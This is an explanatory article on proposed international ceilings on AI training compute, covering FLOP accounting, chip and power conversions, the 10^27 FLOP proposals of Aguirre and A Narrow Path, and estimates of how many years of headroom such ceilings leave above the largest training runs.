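# Training-compute ceilings set above today's largest AI training runs

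## What is a compute ceiling set above the frontier?

A compute ceiling is a rule that forbids training an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Several proposals for international agreements on AI include a ceiling, but they set it at very different levels. Some set it higher than the amount any developer has yet used. When such an agreement took effect, every existing model would remain legal, and developers could still repeat any past training run.

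### Training, and the unit that measures it

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, which computers adjust during training until the model performs well. Most of the work has usually gone into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous and varied body of data. In post-training, developers then train the same model further on chosen examples, or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Running the finished model is called inference, and a ceiling on training does not limit it. A single answer takes far less computation than a training run, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, points out that all the answers a popular model gives can together take several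 orders of magnitude more.

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. The same article compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's FLOP/s would then be the speedometer reading. Because the totals are so large, people write them as powers of ten. 10^27 is a one followed by 27 zeros, and each step in the exponent multiplies by ten, so 10^27 is a hundred times 10^25.

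*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that training Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. It counts six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, two to run the model forward and four to work back through it and calculate how to adjust the parameters. With 405 billion parameters, the total implies about 16 trillion tokens.

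Sources disagree about which computation should count toward the ceiling. Heim and Koessler (2024), in a paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend counting only the large pre-training run, because the known relationships between compute and performance apply to that run and regulators would otherwise have to measure again after every small adjustment. Under the European Union's AI Act, the total includes the computation in all activities meant to improve the model before release. The two totals used to differ little. Erben and colleagues guess that one common form of post-training took about 1% as much compute as pre-training for Llama, but they cite an estimate that post-training took roughly 20% of the whole compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length. If a ceiling counted only pre-training, a developer could stop pre-training just short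 of the limit and then use as much compute again on reinforcement learning.

### Why regulators count computation

A government would like to limit dangerous capability, and training compute is a stand-in for it. The two are linked by scaling laws, which are measured relations between a model's training compute and the error in its predictions. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models in which larger runs fairly consistently reach lower error. Compute also has practical advantages. Developers can estimate it before training starts because they must reserve the chips. Outsiders can check it afterwards against billing records and hardware, often without seeing the model's design. The largest runs cost so much that a high limit affects only a handful of companies.

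Training compute is only a rough proxy for capability. Prediction error falls smoothly as compute increases, but the ability to do a particular task may improve abruptly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of arithmetic, where early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the way tests are scored. Specialised biology models can matter a great deal even when trained with very little compute. Post-training can add as much capability as a fivefold or larger increase in training compute would.

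Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. To account for this, analysts use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods since some base date. A fixed ceiling in FLOP therefore permits more effective compute as methods improve. Setting the ceiling in effective compute would solve this in principle, but there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute.

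### Ceilings and trigger thresholds

A compute ceiling prohibits training runs that use more than a set amount of compute. Most compute thresholds already in law prohibit nothing. The AI Act, for example, sets a trigger threshold, above which developers take on duties but may still train the model. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and secure it against theft and attack. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, makes the same distinction between "regulated" thresholds, above which an activity needs a licence or monitoring, and "strict" thresholds, above which it is prohibited.

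Terminology in the literature is inconsistent. In one passage, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes 10^25 FLOP as an initial ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny, but its scheme as a whole is meant to halt training beyond a threshold. A later survey lists the 10^25 figure as a strict limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) proposes both kinds of limit. It would monitor training runs from 10^22 FLOP upwards and forbid them above 10^24.

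Compute has to be a better proxy for risk when it sets a ceiling than when it triggers evaluations. A ceiling that catches a harmless model prevents it from being built, whereas a trigger only makes the developer spend some time and money on evaluations. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that, because compute is only weakly linked to risk, it should only be used to identify models that deserve a closer look and never to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, an objection that applies to ceilings at any height.

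*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that governments often learn what a system can do only after somebody has trained or even deployed it. A rule against training has to apply before then. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous capabilities cannot find a danger nobody has thought to test for. These points explain why people who want a prohibition in advance keep returning to compute, although neither makes it a better measure of risk.

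### Below, at or above the frontier

The frontier is the largest training run completed by a given date, measured in FLOP. A ceiling's position relative to the frontier determines its impact on the day it takes effect.

A ceiling below the frontier stops work that developers are already doing. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025. They count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed the limit by the middle of that year. Because those models would still exist, the draft also prohibits post-training them with more than 10^23 FLOP. Identifiable companies would have to abandon current projects and would take losses immediately.

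A ceiling at the frontier lets developers repeat the largest training run so far as often as they like, but forbids anything larger. The leading company can't train the larger model it had planned next, though its competitors may still catch up.

A ceiling set above the frontier doesn't require anyone to stop anything on the first day. Its headroom factor is the ceiling divided by the frontier at the same date. If the largest completed run had used 10^26 FLOP, a ceiling of 10^27 would have a headroom factor of ten. The ceiling becomes binding once it stops a run that somebody would otherwise carry out. That could happen before the frontier reaches the ceiling, if a company plans a run that would exceed it, or it could never happen, if larger runs stop being worth their cost. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so headroom factors usually rely on outside estimates of the frontier.

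Whether a ceiling is "above the frontier" depends on the date. In 2017, only two models had been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. By the time *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* appeared, more than 200 had. A limit slightly above 10^23 FLOP would have looked generous in 2017 but would have ruled out most of those later models.

### From FLOP to chips and electricity

Nobody can see a FLOP from outside a building. Inspectors can count chips, and utilities can meter power, so a ceiling has to be translated into both. The conversion is a multiplication:

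FLOP = number of chips × speed per chip in FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that training achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. According to Erben and colleagues, utilisation is usually 20% to 60% for language models, and a large run usually takes two to four months.

Two of the proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's table place their prohibition at 10^27 FLOP. NVIDIA's H100 is a chip that many developers have used for large training runs. At 10^15 FLOP/s and 40% utilisation, one H100 delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). A developer would therefore need roughly 290,000 of them to finish a 10^27 FLOP run in that time. If each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, the network and the cooling,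 the site would draw about 0.4 gigawatts.

The round figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is about half the speed NVIDIA lists for the H100. NVIDIA's table gives 1,979 teraFLOPS, or nearly 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, in the 16-bit number format common in training. That number has an asterisk because, according to a copy of the table from the reseller Colfax, it assumes sparsity, a technique that skips calculations on parameters set to zero. Without sparsity the speed is half as high, about 989 teraFLOPS, which is within about 1% of the round figure.

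The power figure is also consistent with published estimates and measurements. NVIDIA rates the H100 chip alone at up to 700 watts. The formula in *Estimation*, by the research institute Epoch AI, multiplies chip power by 1.82 for the rest of the server equipment and by 1.14 for cooling and other losses at the site, which gives 1.45 kilowatts per H100. Epoch AI's combined factor for newer systems at peak load is 2.44, which would give 1.7 kilowatts. Measured power was lower. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) reports that a server with eight H100s, rated at 10.2 kilowatts, drew at most 8.4 kilowatts in training, or 1.2 kilowatts per chip after applying the same site factor of 1.14. These figures put the run at about 0.35 to 0.5 gigawatts.

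The other assumptions matter more, as a few variations on the same run make plain.

| Run of 10^27 FLOP on H100 chips | Chips | Power at 1.4 kW per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days, 40% utilisation | 290,000 | 0.41 GW |
| 100 days, 20% utilisation | 580,000 | 0.81 GW |
| 100 days, 60% utilisation | 190,000 | 0.27 GW |
| 200 days, 40% utilisation | 145,000 | 0.20 GW |
| 100 days, 40% utilisation, 8-bit numbers | 145,000 | 0.20 GW |

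The last row reflects the H100's doubled speed when it uses less precise numbers. Newer chips change the figures in every row. Epoch AI assumes that computation per watt will keep improving by a factor of 1.26 a year, which would halve the electricity needed for a given run in three years.

The formula gives a plausible training time for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100s using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the run would have taken 67 days, within the usual two to four months. But such estimates are too imprecise to settle cases close to a limit. Erben and colleagues compared estimates from hardware with estimates from parameters and data for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A run that its developer honestly puts at 0.8 × 10^27 FLOP could come out above 10^27 by the other method, so an agreement would have to specify which method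 to use.

A higher ceiling also makes cheating harder to hide, because breaking it in a given time takes more chips. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find a data centre of about 10,000 H100s if nobody has tried to hide it, and that 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre container with no distinctive features on the outside. At 40% utilisation, the 10,000 chips would take almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, while the 100 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in under ten months.

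### The dispute over high ceilings

Supporters say that a high ceiling is easier to agree and gives the parties time to prepare. No government has to order a company to stop, and no company has to discard a model. The parties give up a future option whose value they can only guess at, and for a while they may all believe that they lose nothing against their rivals. Meanwhile they could build the means to verify each other's compliance, such as registers of chips, inspections, and devices that record what a data centre is computing. Some of this equipment does not exist in usable form, and Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that several of their own mechanisms, especially those that require changes to the chips, are not ready. The argument depends on whether states sign more readily when a limit lies above current practice and whether they then use the time to prepare, and history can help to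 judge both.

Critics say such a ceiling is symbolic and binds too late. They see it as a shallow agreement that requires little the parties would not have done anyway, and that governments may sign instead of something stronger. It could bind too late because, as Koopmanschap and Barten expect, algorithmic progress will reduce the compute that dangerous capabilities require. A limit must therefore come down over time to keep covering them, and a ceiling above the frontier forbids none of the runs researchers have used so far to find better methods. (Even for caps low enough to impede that research, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that doubling the cap makes relatively little difference.) Companies would also keep buying chips. By the time the limit stopped anyone, they might have a compute overhang, meaning enough installed capacity for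 far larger runs than the rules allow, which would give them a strong reason to want the limit raised.

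## Who has proposed such a ceiling, and at what level?

Two detailed proposals put the ceiling at 10^27 FLOP. One is by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The other is by Andrea Miotti and co-authors. Aguirre and Miotti had both written about compute limits in 2023, when neither wanted a ceiling well above the largest training runs of the time.

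### The proposals of 2023

Miotti (2023) drafted a 14-article treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Article II gives starting values for two thresholds, although the abstract mentions only an "agreed-upon" threshold. Each state would prohibit AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. Above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as information security rules and outside audits.

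When Miotti published the ceiling, it was already far below the compute used in the largest training runs. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) cites Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which is 20 times the ceiling. The draft also forbids the possession and use of systems above the ceiling, so a state that joined would have had to ban GPT-4. A separate clause prohibits human-level AI and superintelligence (AI that exceeds people in most or all domains), however little compute they take.

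*Taking control* (2023) describes a route to such a treaty. The United States and the United Kingdom would first impose national caps and prepare to halt dangerous development in an emergency. The first country to do so would then draft the treaty, and a new international organisation would enforce the global cap.

Aguirre's 2023 essay did not specify a level. It proposed limits of N yottaFLOP for training (one yottaFLOP is 10^24 FLOP) and M petaFLOP/s for running a model (one petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s), with registration of training runs starting at N/100 yottaFLOP. His argument still implies a rough level, since he wanted to stop about where the field then stood, because nobody knows how far AI can advance before people lose control of it and because a race becomes harder to interrupt as it goes on. He suspected that about 10^25 FLOP might mark the boundary between systems that compete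 with people and systems that surpass them. In a footnote about consumer graphics cards, he considered cutoffs of 10^25 FLOP for training and 10^16 FLOP/s for running. He estimated that 10^16 FLOP/s was enough for a system like GPT-4 to process text at human speed.

### The move to 10^27

Aguirre (2025) proposed specific limits in *Keep the Future Human*, published in March 2025. In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, he asks every country that hosts AI systems to impose a hard limit of 10^27 FLOP on training and 10^20 FLOP/s on running a model. Developers would report the compute of any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. The training limit is 100 times the cutoff he tentatively suggested in 2023, and the speed limit is 10,000 times the earlier one. Assuming roughly 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, 10^20 FLOP/s is the full speed of 100,000 H100s.

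Aguirre lays out four steps towards an international ceiling in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*. The US government begins by asking companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request covers companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there. The last condition would reach less far than it seems, since by Aguirre's account TSMC of Taiwan makes the vast majority of the relevant chips. The government also encourages other countries to take similar steps and warns that it may lift its own pause if they refuse.

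Within about a year, the US government requires companies to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP and requires chip makers to add controls to their hardware and its software. Any cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) then needs regular permission to keep computing. A remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips, grants this permission and receives data on how the cluster is used.

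The third step is an agreement between the United States, China and any other country that hosts advanced chip manufacturing. These countries set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and hold their chip makers to requirements at least as strong as the American ones, while export controls keep the best hardware from countries that stay out. In the last step, the chips send reports directly to the agency, and the members agree on limits that become law in each country. The 10^27 figure is therefore part of the opening American request. Aguirre recommends it as a starting point for every country, but the members would negotiate the international ceiling in the last step, and the agency could later raise or lower it.

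Other rules would apply below the ceiling. If a model combined strong autonomy, generality and intelligence, its developer would need a national authority to approve a safety and security plan before training began. The developer would also face strict liability, which applies to harm even without fault. One way to avoid strict liability would be to stay under a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the caps, which for training means at most 10^26 FLOP.

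*A Narrow Path*, a later plan by Miotti and co-authors, aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Koopmanschap and Barten, citing a version dated April 2025, list its ceiling as 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the ceiling in Miotti's treaty draft, and its speed limit as 10^19 FLOP/s. Developers would need licences from 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s, and for any modification that makes a model more capable, regardless of the compute used. In one policy brief, the campaign group ControlAI also sets the threshold for a training licence at 10^25 FLOP. In another, it proposes making national AI safety institutes independent regulators that can license developers.

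The speed limit in *A Narrow Path* could be stricter than the ceiling. Koopmanschap and Barten's table does not separate speed during training from speed in operation. If the limit covers training, a developer working at 10^19 FLOP/s would need 10^8 seconds, or more than three years, to reach 10^27 FLOP. Few developers would wait that long, so the speed limit would keep large runs well below the ceiling. Under Aguirre's looser limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, a run could reach the ceiling in 116 days even if the limit applied to training.

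Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path*. He describes it as more centralised than his own plan, because it would funnel all frontier development through a single international body, and he expects it to need more political will.

### What counts towards the total

How strict a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP is depends on what computation the parties count. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre counts more than Heim and Koessler, who would count only the main pre-training run. He includes any digital computation if changing it could have changed an output of the finished model, and he also includes doubtful cases. He calls this set the "compute causal graph", and it includes the training run, any later fine-tuning and the preparation of the data. If the data came from another AI model, that model's training counts too, unless a person has significantly changed the data.

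Synthetic data, meaning training data that an AI model has written, can therefore add a lot to a model's compute total under this rule. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 6 × 10^26 FLOP, then uses its answers to train a smaller one with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a technique called distillation. Neither run exceeds 10^27 FLOP, but Aguirre's total for the smaller model includes both, so it comes to at least 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP and the model is illegal. If the parties counted only pre-training, the same model would use half of the 10^27 FLOP limit.

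The totals also accumulate across generations. If each model learned from the outputs of the one before, a company could not keep training models just below the ceiling, because the second would already exceed it. The ceiling would constrain such a company while its largest single run was still well short of 10^27 FLOP. A headroom factor that compares Aguirre's ceiling with the largest run, as most estimates of the frontier would, therefore overstates the room a developer has.

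Some parts of the rule would be hard to apply. Aguirre does not define a "significant" human change, so a company that hired people to edit its synthetic data might claim to have reset the count. On a strict reading, training on one unedited web page written by an AI model would add that model's entire training compute to the total, and developers who collect billions of pages can't trace the origin of each. The rule is looser for experiments, because it doesn't count trial models that are discarded on the basis of human judgement. A developer could therefore use several times the ceiling's compute on trials and keep the best model.

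The speed limit is similarly ambiguous. Aguirre defines a model's speed in operation as the compute that goes into its next output, divided by the time between outputs. Thousands of copies that answer separate users do not influence one another, so by this definition each copy would have its own speed. But he also suggests approximating speed by that of the whole cluster, which would add the copies together. A popular service could therefore exceed the limit by the second method but not by the first.

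The proposals also differ on what counts as a FLOP. Miotti's draft treaty defines it as an operation on 32-bit numbers, rather than the usual 16-bit ones, and gives no conversion rate. In 2023 Aguirre preferred 16-bit operations and noted that a chip's speed can vary tenfold with its design and the precision of the arithmetic. By 2025 he wanted standards organisations to settle the matter, starting with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published guidelines for counting, but Aguirre considers them less precise than his own method and says they leave out more of the compute.

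### The levels side by side

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which specify a compute threshold. The table below lists those four and the two texts from 2023.

| Proposal | Ceiling on training (FLOP) | Speed limit (FLOP/s) | Duties begin at (FLOP) | Ceiling against the frontier at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, treaty draft, 2023 | 10^24 | none | 10^21 | below |
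| Aguirre, essay, 2023 | left open | left open | 1/100 of the ceiling | roughly level |
| *A Narrow Path*, version of April 2025 | 10^27 | 10^19 | 10^25 | above |
| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human*, March 2025 | 10^27 | 10^20 | 10^25 | above |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10^25 | none listed | none listed | below |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^24 | none listed | 10^22 | below |

The highest ceiling is a thousand times the lowest, so a 100-day run that takes 290,000 H100s at the highest takes about 290 at the lowest. Scher and colleagues would therefore monitor far smaller installations, starting at 16 H100s according to Koopmanschap and Barten, whereas Aguirre's hardware controls start at about 1,000.

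The highest ceiling in the survey is 10^27 FLOP. The survey does not cover every proposed ceiling, because Koopmanschap and Barten selected proposals that describe enforcement or verification in detail and left out those that mainly discuss institutions. The four proposals that name no threshold focus on verification methods, which could be used for ceilings at various levels.

### Did the authors intend the headroom?

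Miotti's treaty draft and the agreements by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Scher and colleagues leave no room above today's largest training runs. Aguirre's 2025 ceiling of 10^27 FLOP does. In a note to the figure, he writes that it is more than anyone had used for an AI system so far, and that a larger or smaller number might turn out to be justified as people learn how capability grows with compute. He gives no reason for the size of the gap, and the ceiling looks like a round number that happened to lie above the largest runs.

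He does argue that his plan is practical, since it would burden only a few large companies and existing chips could support a first version. This resembles the claim that a high ceiling is easier to agree on. But he made the same argument in nearly the same words in 2023, when he wanted AI development to stop at about its existing level, so it supports compute limits in general rather than specifically a ceiling above today's largest training runs.

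The purpose of the ceiling explains the gap better. Aguirre wants it to stop a runaway to superintelligence. He concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to keep artificial general intelligence from becoming powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limit is quite low, and he leaves that problem mainly to liability and licensing. A ceiling meant only to stop the runaway can be higher. Even so, the level fits poorly with his caution. In 2025 he still called it dangerous to build systems first and decide afterwards whether they are unsafe, yet his ceiling allows a hundred times the compute at which he suspected, in 2023, that superhuman systems might begin.

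The reason for the level in *A Narrow Path* is less clear, because Koopmanschap and Barten report the number but not the reasoning. *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, which seems to call for a lasting barrier. Its licences and speed limit would restrict developers from the start, however far the ceiling was above today's largest training runs. Aguirre proposes that governments start at 10^27 FLOP and adjust the limit as appropriate, but he does not say how long the limit should stay above the largest runs.

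## How many years of headroom would a ceiling give?

How long a ceiling stays above the largest training runs depends on how many times larger it is at the start and how fast those runs grow. Measured from the largest run known in mid-2025, a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP had about five to eight months of headroom. Developers have probably passed it by now, although no public figure confirms this. Each tenfold increase in the ceiling adds roughly one and a half to two years.

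### The largest known runs

The figures for the frontier are outside estimates, mostly by Epoch AI.

| Model | Developer | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | more than 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 |

Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's dataset to exceed 10^26 FLOP (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

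The Grok 4 estimate is shaky. Epoch AI based it on what it knew about Grok 3 and on xAI's often vague public statements, and warns of significant uncertainty. It estimated that training took 246 million H100-hours (hours of work by a single H100 chip) and cost about $490 million. At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the chips would perform 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. A total of 5 × 10^26 FLOP therefore implies 57% utilisation, near the top of the usual 20% to 60% range. At 40% utilisation, the total would be 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

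Grok 4's training compute could be lower still. According to TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025), xAI spent as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training. Chips tend to run at lower utilisation in reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of the time writing attempts one token at a time. If half the hours ran at 40% utilisation and half at 10%, Grok 4 used only about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

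### The calculation

If the frontier grows by a constant factor each year, the headroom in years is

years = log(ceiling ÷ frontier) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

The headroom in years is the number of times the frontier must be multiplied by its annual growth factor to reach the ceiling. If the frontier starts at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and grows fivefold a year, it reaches 2.5 × 10^27 after one year and 1.25 × 10^28 after two, so it passes a ceiling of 10^28 shortly before the end of the second year.

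Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The table gives the years of headroom at that rate and at a slower rate of threefold a year, counted from Grok 4's release in July 2025.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | Headroom factor | Years at 5x | Reached at 5x | Years at 3x | Reached at 3x |
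|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 2 | 0.4 | December 2025 | 0.6 | February 2026 |
| 10^28 | 20 | 1.9 | May 2027 | 2.7 | April 2028 |
| 10^29 | 200 | 3.3 | October 2028 | 4.8 | May 2030 |

These are release dates, but a ceiling has to stop a run before it starts. A model released in mid-December 2025 after three months of training must have started training by mid-September. A government that adopted a 10^27 ceiling on the day Grok 4 was released would have had about two months before such a run began.

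Each tenfold increase in the ceiling adds 1.4 years of headroom if training compute grows fivefold a year, or 2.1 years if it grows threefold. Negotiators who want a given number of years can find the ceiling they need by multiplying the frontier by the annual growth factor once for each year. Starting from Grok 4, five years of headroom would require a ceiling of about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP at fivefold growth, or 1.2 × 10^29 at threefold.

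An error in the frontier estimate shifts the date for every ceiling by the same amount. If the true frontier is half the estimate, each ceiling gives 0.4 more years at fivefold growth, which doubles the headroom under 10^27 but adds only about an eighth to the headroom under 10^29. With the lowest of the Grok 4 figures above, 2.2 × 10^26, the fivefold trend would have reached 10^27 in June 2026 instead of December 2025. An error in the growth rate shifts the dates for higher ceilings more. Going from fivefold to threefold growth adds two or three months under 10^27 and a year and a half under 10^29.

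The rule for counting compute has an effect of similar size. If half of Grok 4's compute went into reinforcement learning and the agreement counted only pre-training, the model would count as 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The headroom under 10^27 would double to about ten months if compute grew fivefold a year.

### Has anyone passed 10^27?

Neither developers nor Epoch AI appear to have published an estimate of training compute, in FLOP, for any closed model released in 2026. When developers disclose too little for a direct estimate, Epoch AI has sometimes inferred training compute from benchmark scores. This becomes less reliable as methods improve, because a high score may then come from a better method rather than a larger run.

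The best candidate for a larger run is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI said the training run was its largest so far and used more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). NVIDIA's chief executive said in a post that the chips were NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell model (PC Gamer, *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, 2026). OpenAI has not said how long the run took.

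A rough range for Astra's training compute is still possible. Epoch AI puts the computing power of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at about 250,000 H100s between December 2025 and May 2026, which would match 100,000 chips each 2.5 times as fast as an H100. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would perform 0.9 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Two months at 20% would give 2.6 × 10^26, about half of the estimate for Grok 4, and four months at 60% would give 1.6 × 10^27. If OpenAI did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, the upper figure could double. Astra may therefore be above or below the ceiling that Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* propose.

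Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, mentions suggestions that xAI had already completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, but calls the claim dubious because other estimates were closer to 10^26. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, says in the article that a run of 10^27 would need at least 200,000 chips and probably more. He estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025 but needed many of them to serve customers and run experiments. He expected no new pre-training run of that size until 2027. His forecast leaves out post-training, so a model's total compute could pass 10^27 sooner and still be consistent with it.

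Other forecasters treated the date as uncertain. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) whether anyone would train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. On the fivefold trend, the largest training runs would have just passed ten times that amount by then.

### The two 10^27 proposals, then and now

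Aguirre's proposal and the relevant version of *A Narrow Path* date from March and April 2025. Grok 3 had come out in February, so the frontier was already above 10^26 FLOP and both ceilings started with a headroom factor below ten, probably well below. OpenAI had also released GPT-4.5 in February, and Epoch AI guesses in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train than Grok 4. If cost is a fair guide to compute, the frontier that spring may have been close to 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the headroom factor not much above two.

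The proposed ceilings were two to ten times the compute of the largest training run. With training compute growing fivefold a year from February 2025, the largest runs would have reached the ceilings in 0.4 to 1.4 years, between the summer of 2025 and the summer of 2026. Aguirre's plan allows about a year just for the US government to make registration compulsory, and the international agreement comes after that. On most of these estimates, training runs would have reached the ceiling before the agreement existed.

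The position in October 2026 depends on what one assumes about the past 15 months.

| Assumption about the frontier in October 2026 | Frontier (FLOP) | Headroom factor of a 10^27 ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has exceeded Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 2 |
| Astra, four months at 60% utilisation | 1.6 × 10^27 | 0.6 |
| Threefold yearly growth since Grok 4 | 2.0 × 10^27 | 0.5 |
| Fivefold yearly growth since Grok 4 | 3.7 × 10^27 | 0.3 |

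A factor below one means the ceiling is now below the frontier. A government that adopted 10^27 today to leave developers some room might instead outlaw the largest existing model, or at least a repeat of its training run.

### Is fivefold growth still the right rate?

From GPT-4 to Grok 4, estimated training compute rose 25-fold in 2.3 years, or fourfold a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range. If nobody has trained anything larger since, the average from GPT-4 to October 2026 drops to about 2.5-fold a year. The average can't be much lower than that, because the record for the largest training run can't go down.

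GPT-5 is the main reason to doubt the old trend. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT generation, but Epoch AI thinks it very likely that GPT-5 used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to train models to reason at length, and extra post-training became unusually good value. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. For example, a developer could match a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

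OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, it didn't because scaling up post-training takes many experiments and specially made training tasks, both of which take longer with a large model, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. The company still bought more compute overall. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

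Epoch AI expected the slowdown to be temporary. By one estimate it cites, developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. If post-training starts at 1% of pre-training compute, two such increases make them equal, and a third makes the whole run much larger. Grok 4 seems to have already used as much compute for post-training as for pre-training. Astra, which OpenAI calls its largest run, fits Epoch AI's prediction that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5.

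The episode also showed that the most capable models need not be the largest. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, or under 6 × 10^25 FLOP. A company at that level could have increased its training compute at least 16-fold before reaching a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, which would take more than 1.7 years at fivefold annual growth. xAI could only have doubled its compute, so at the same growth rate it would have reached the ceiling more than a year sooner.

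The companies kept building data centres, and Epoch AI warned that training compute could come back "with a vengeance". The formula assumes smooth growth, but the largest training runs grow in jumps, since a company with a lot of unused capacity can use several times more compute than in its previous largest run. NVIDIA's chief executive says there are already plans to bring 400,000 chips online for whatever follows Astra. If OpenAI used all of them for 100 days at 40% utilisation, it would reach about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

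### Power, chips and money to 2030

Physical limits no longer keep training runs below a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site could complete over 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month, or 4 × 10^26 FLOP. At that rate, one site in December 2025 could already have reached the ceiling in ten weeks, but its owner needed the chips for other work.

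A run of 10^28 FLOP is harder. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, and its simulations of errors in the data give a range of 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold. It expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2, which is equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, until the second half of 2027. At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 would need almost nine months for 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI expects sites equivalent to about 3.5 million H100s around the end of 2027, and one of those could finish the run in under three months.

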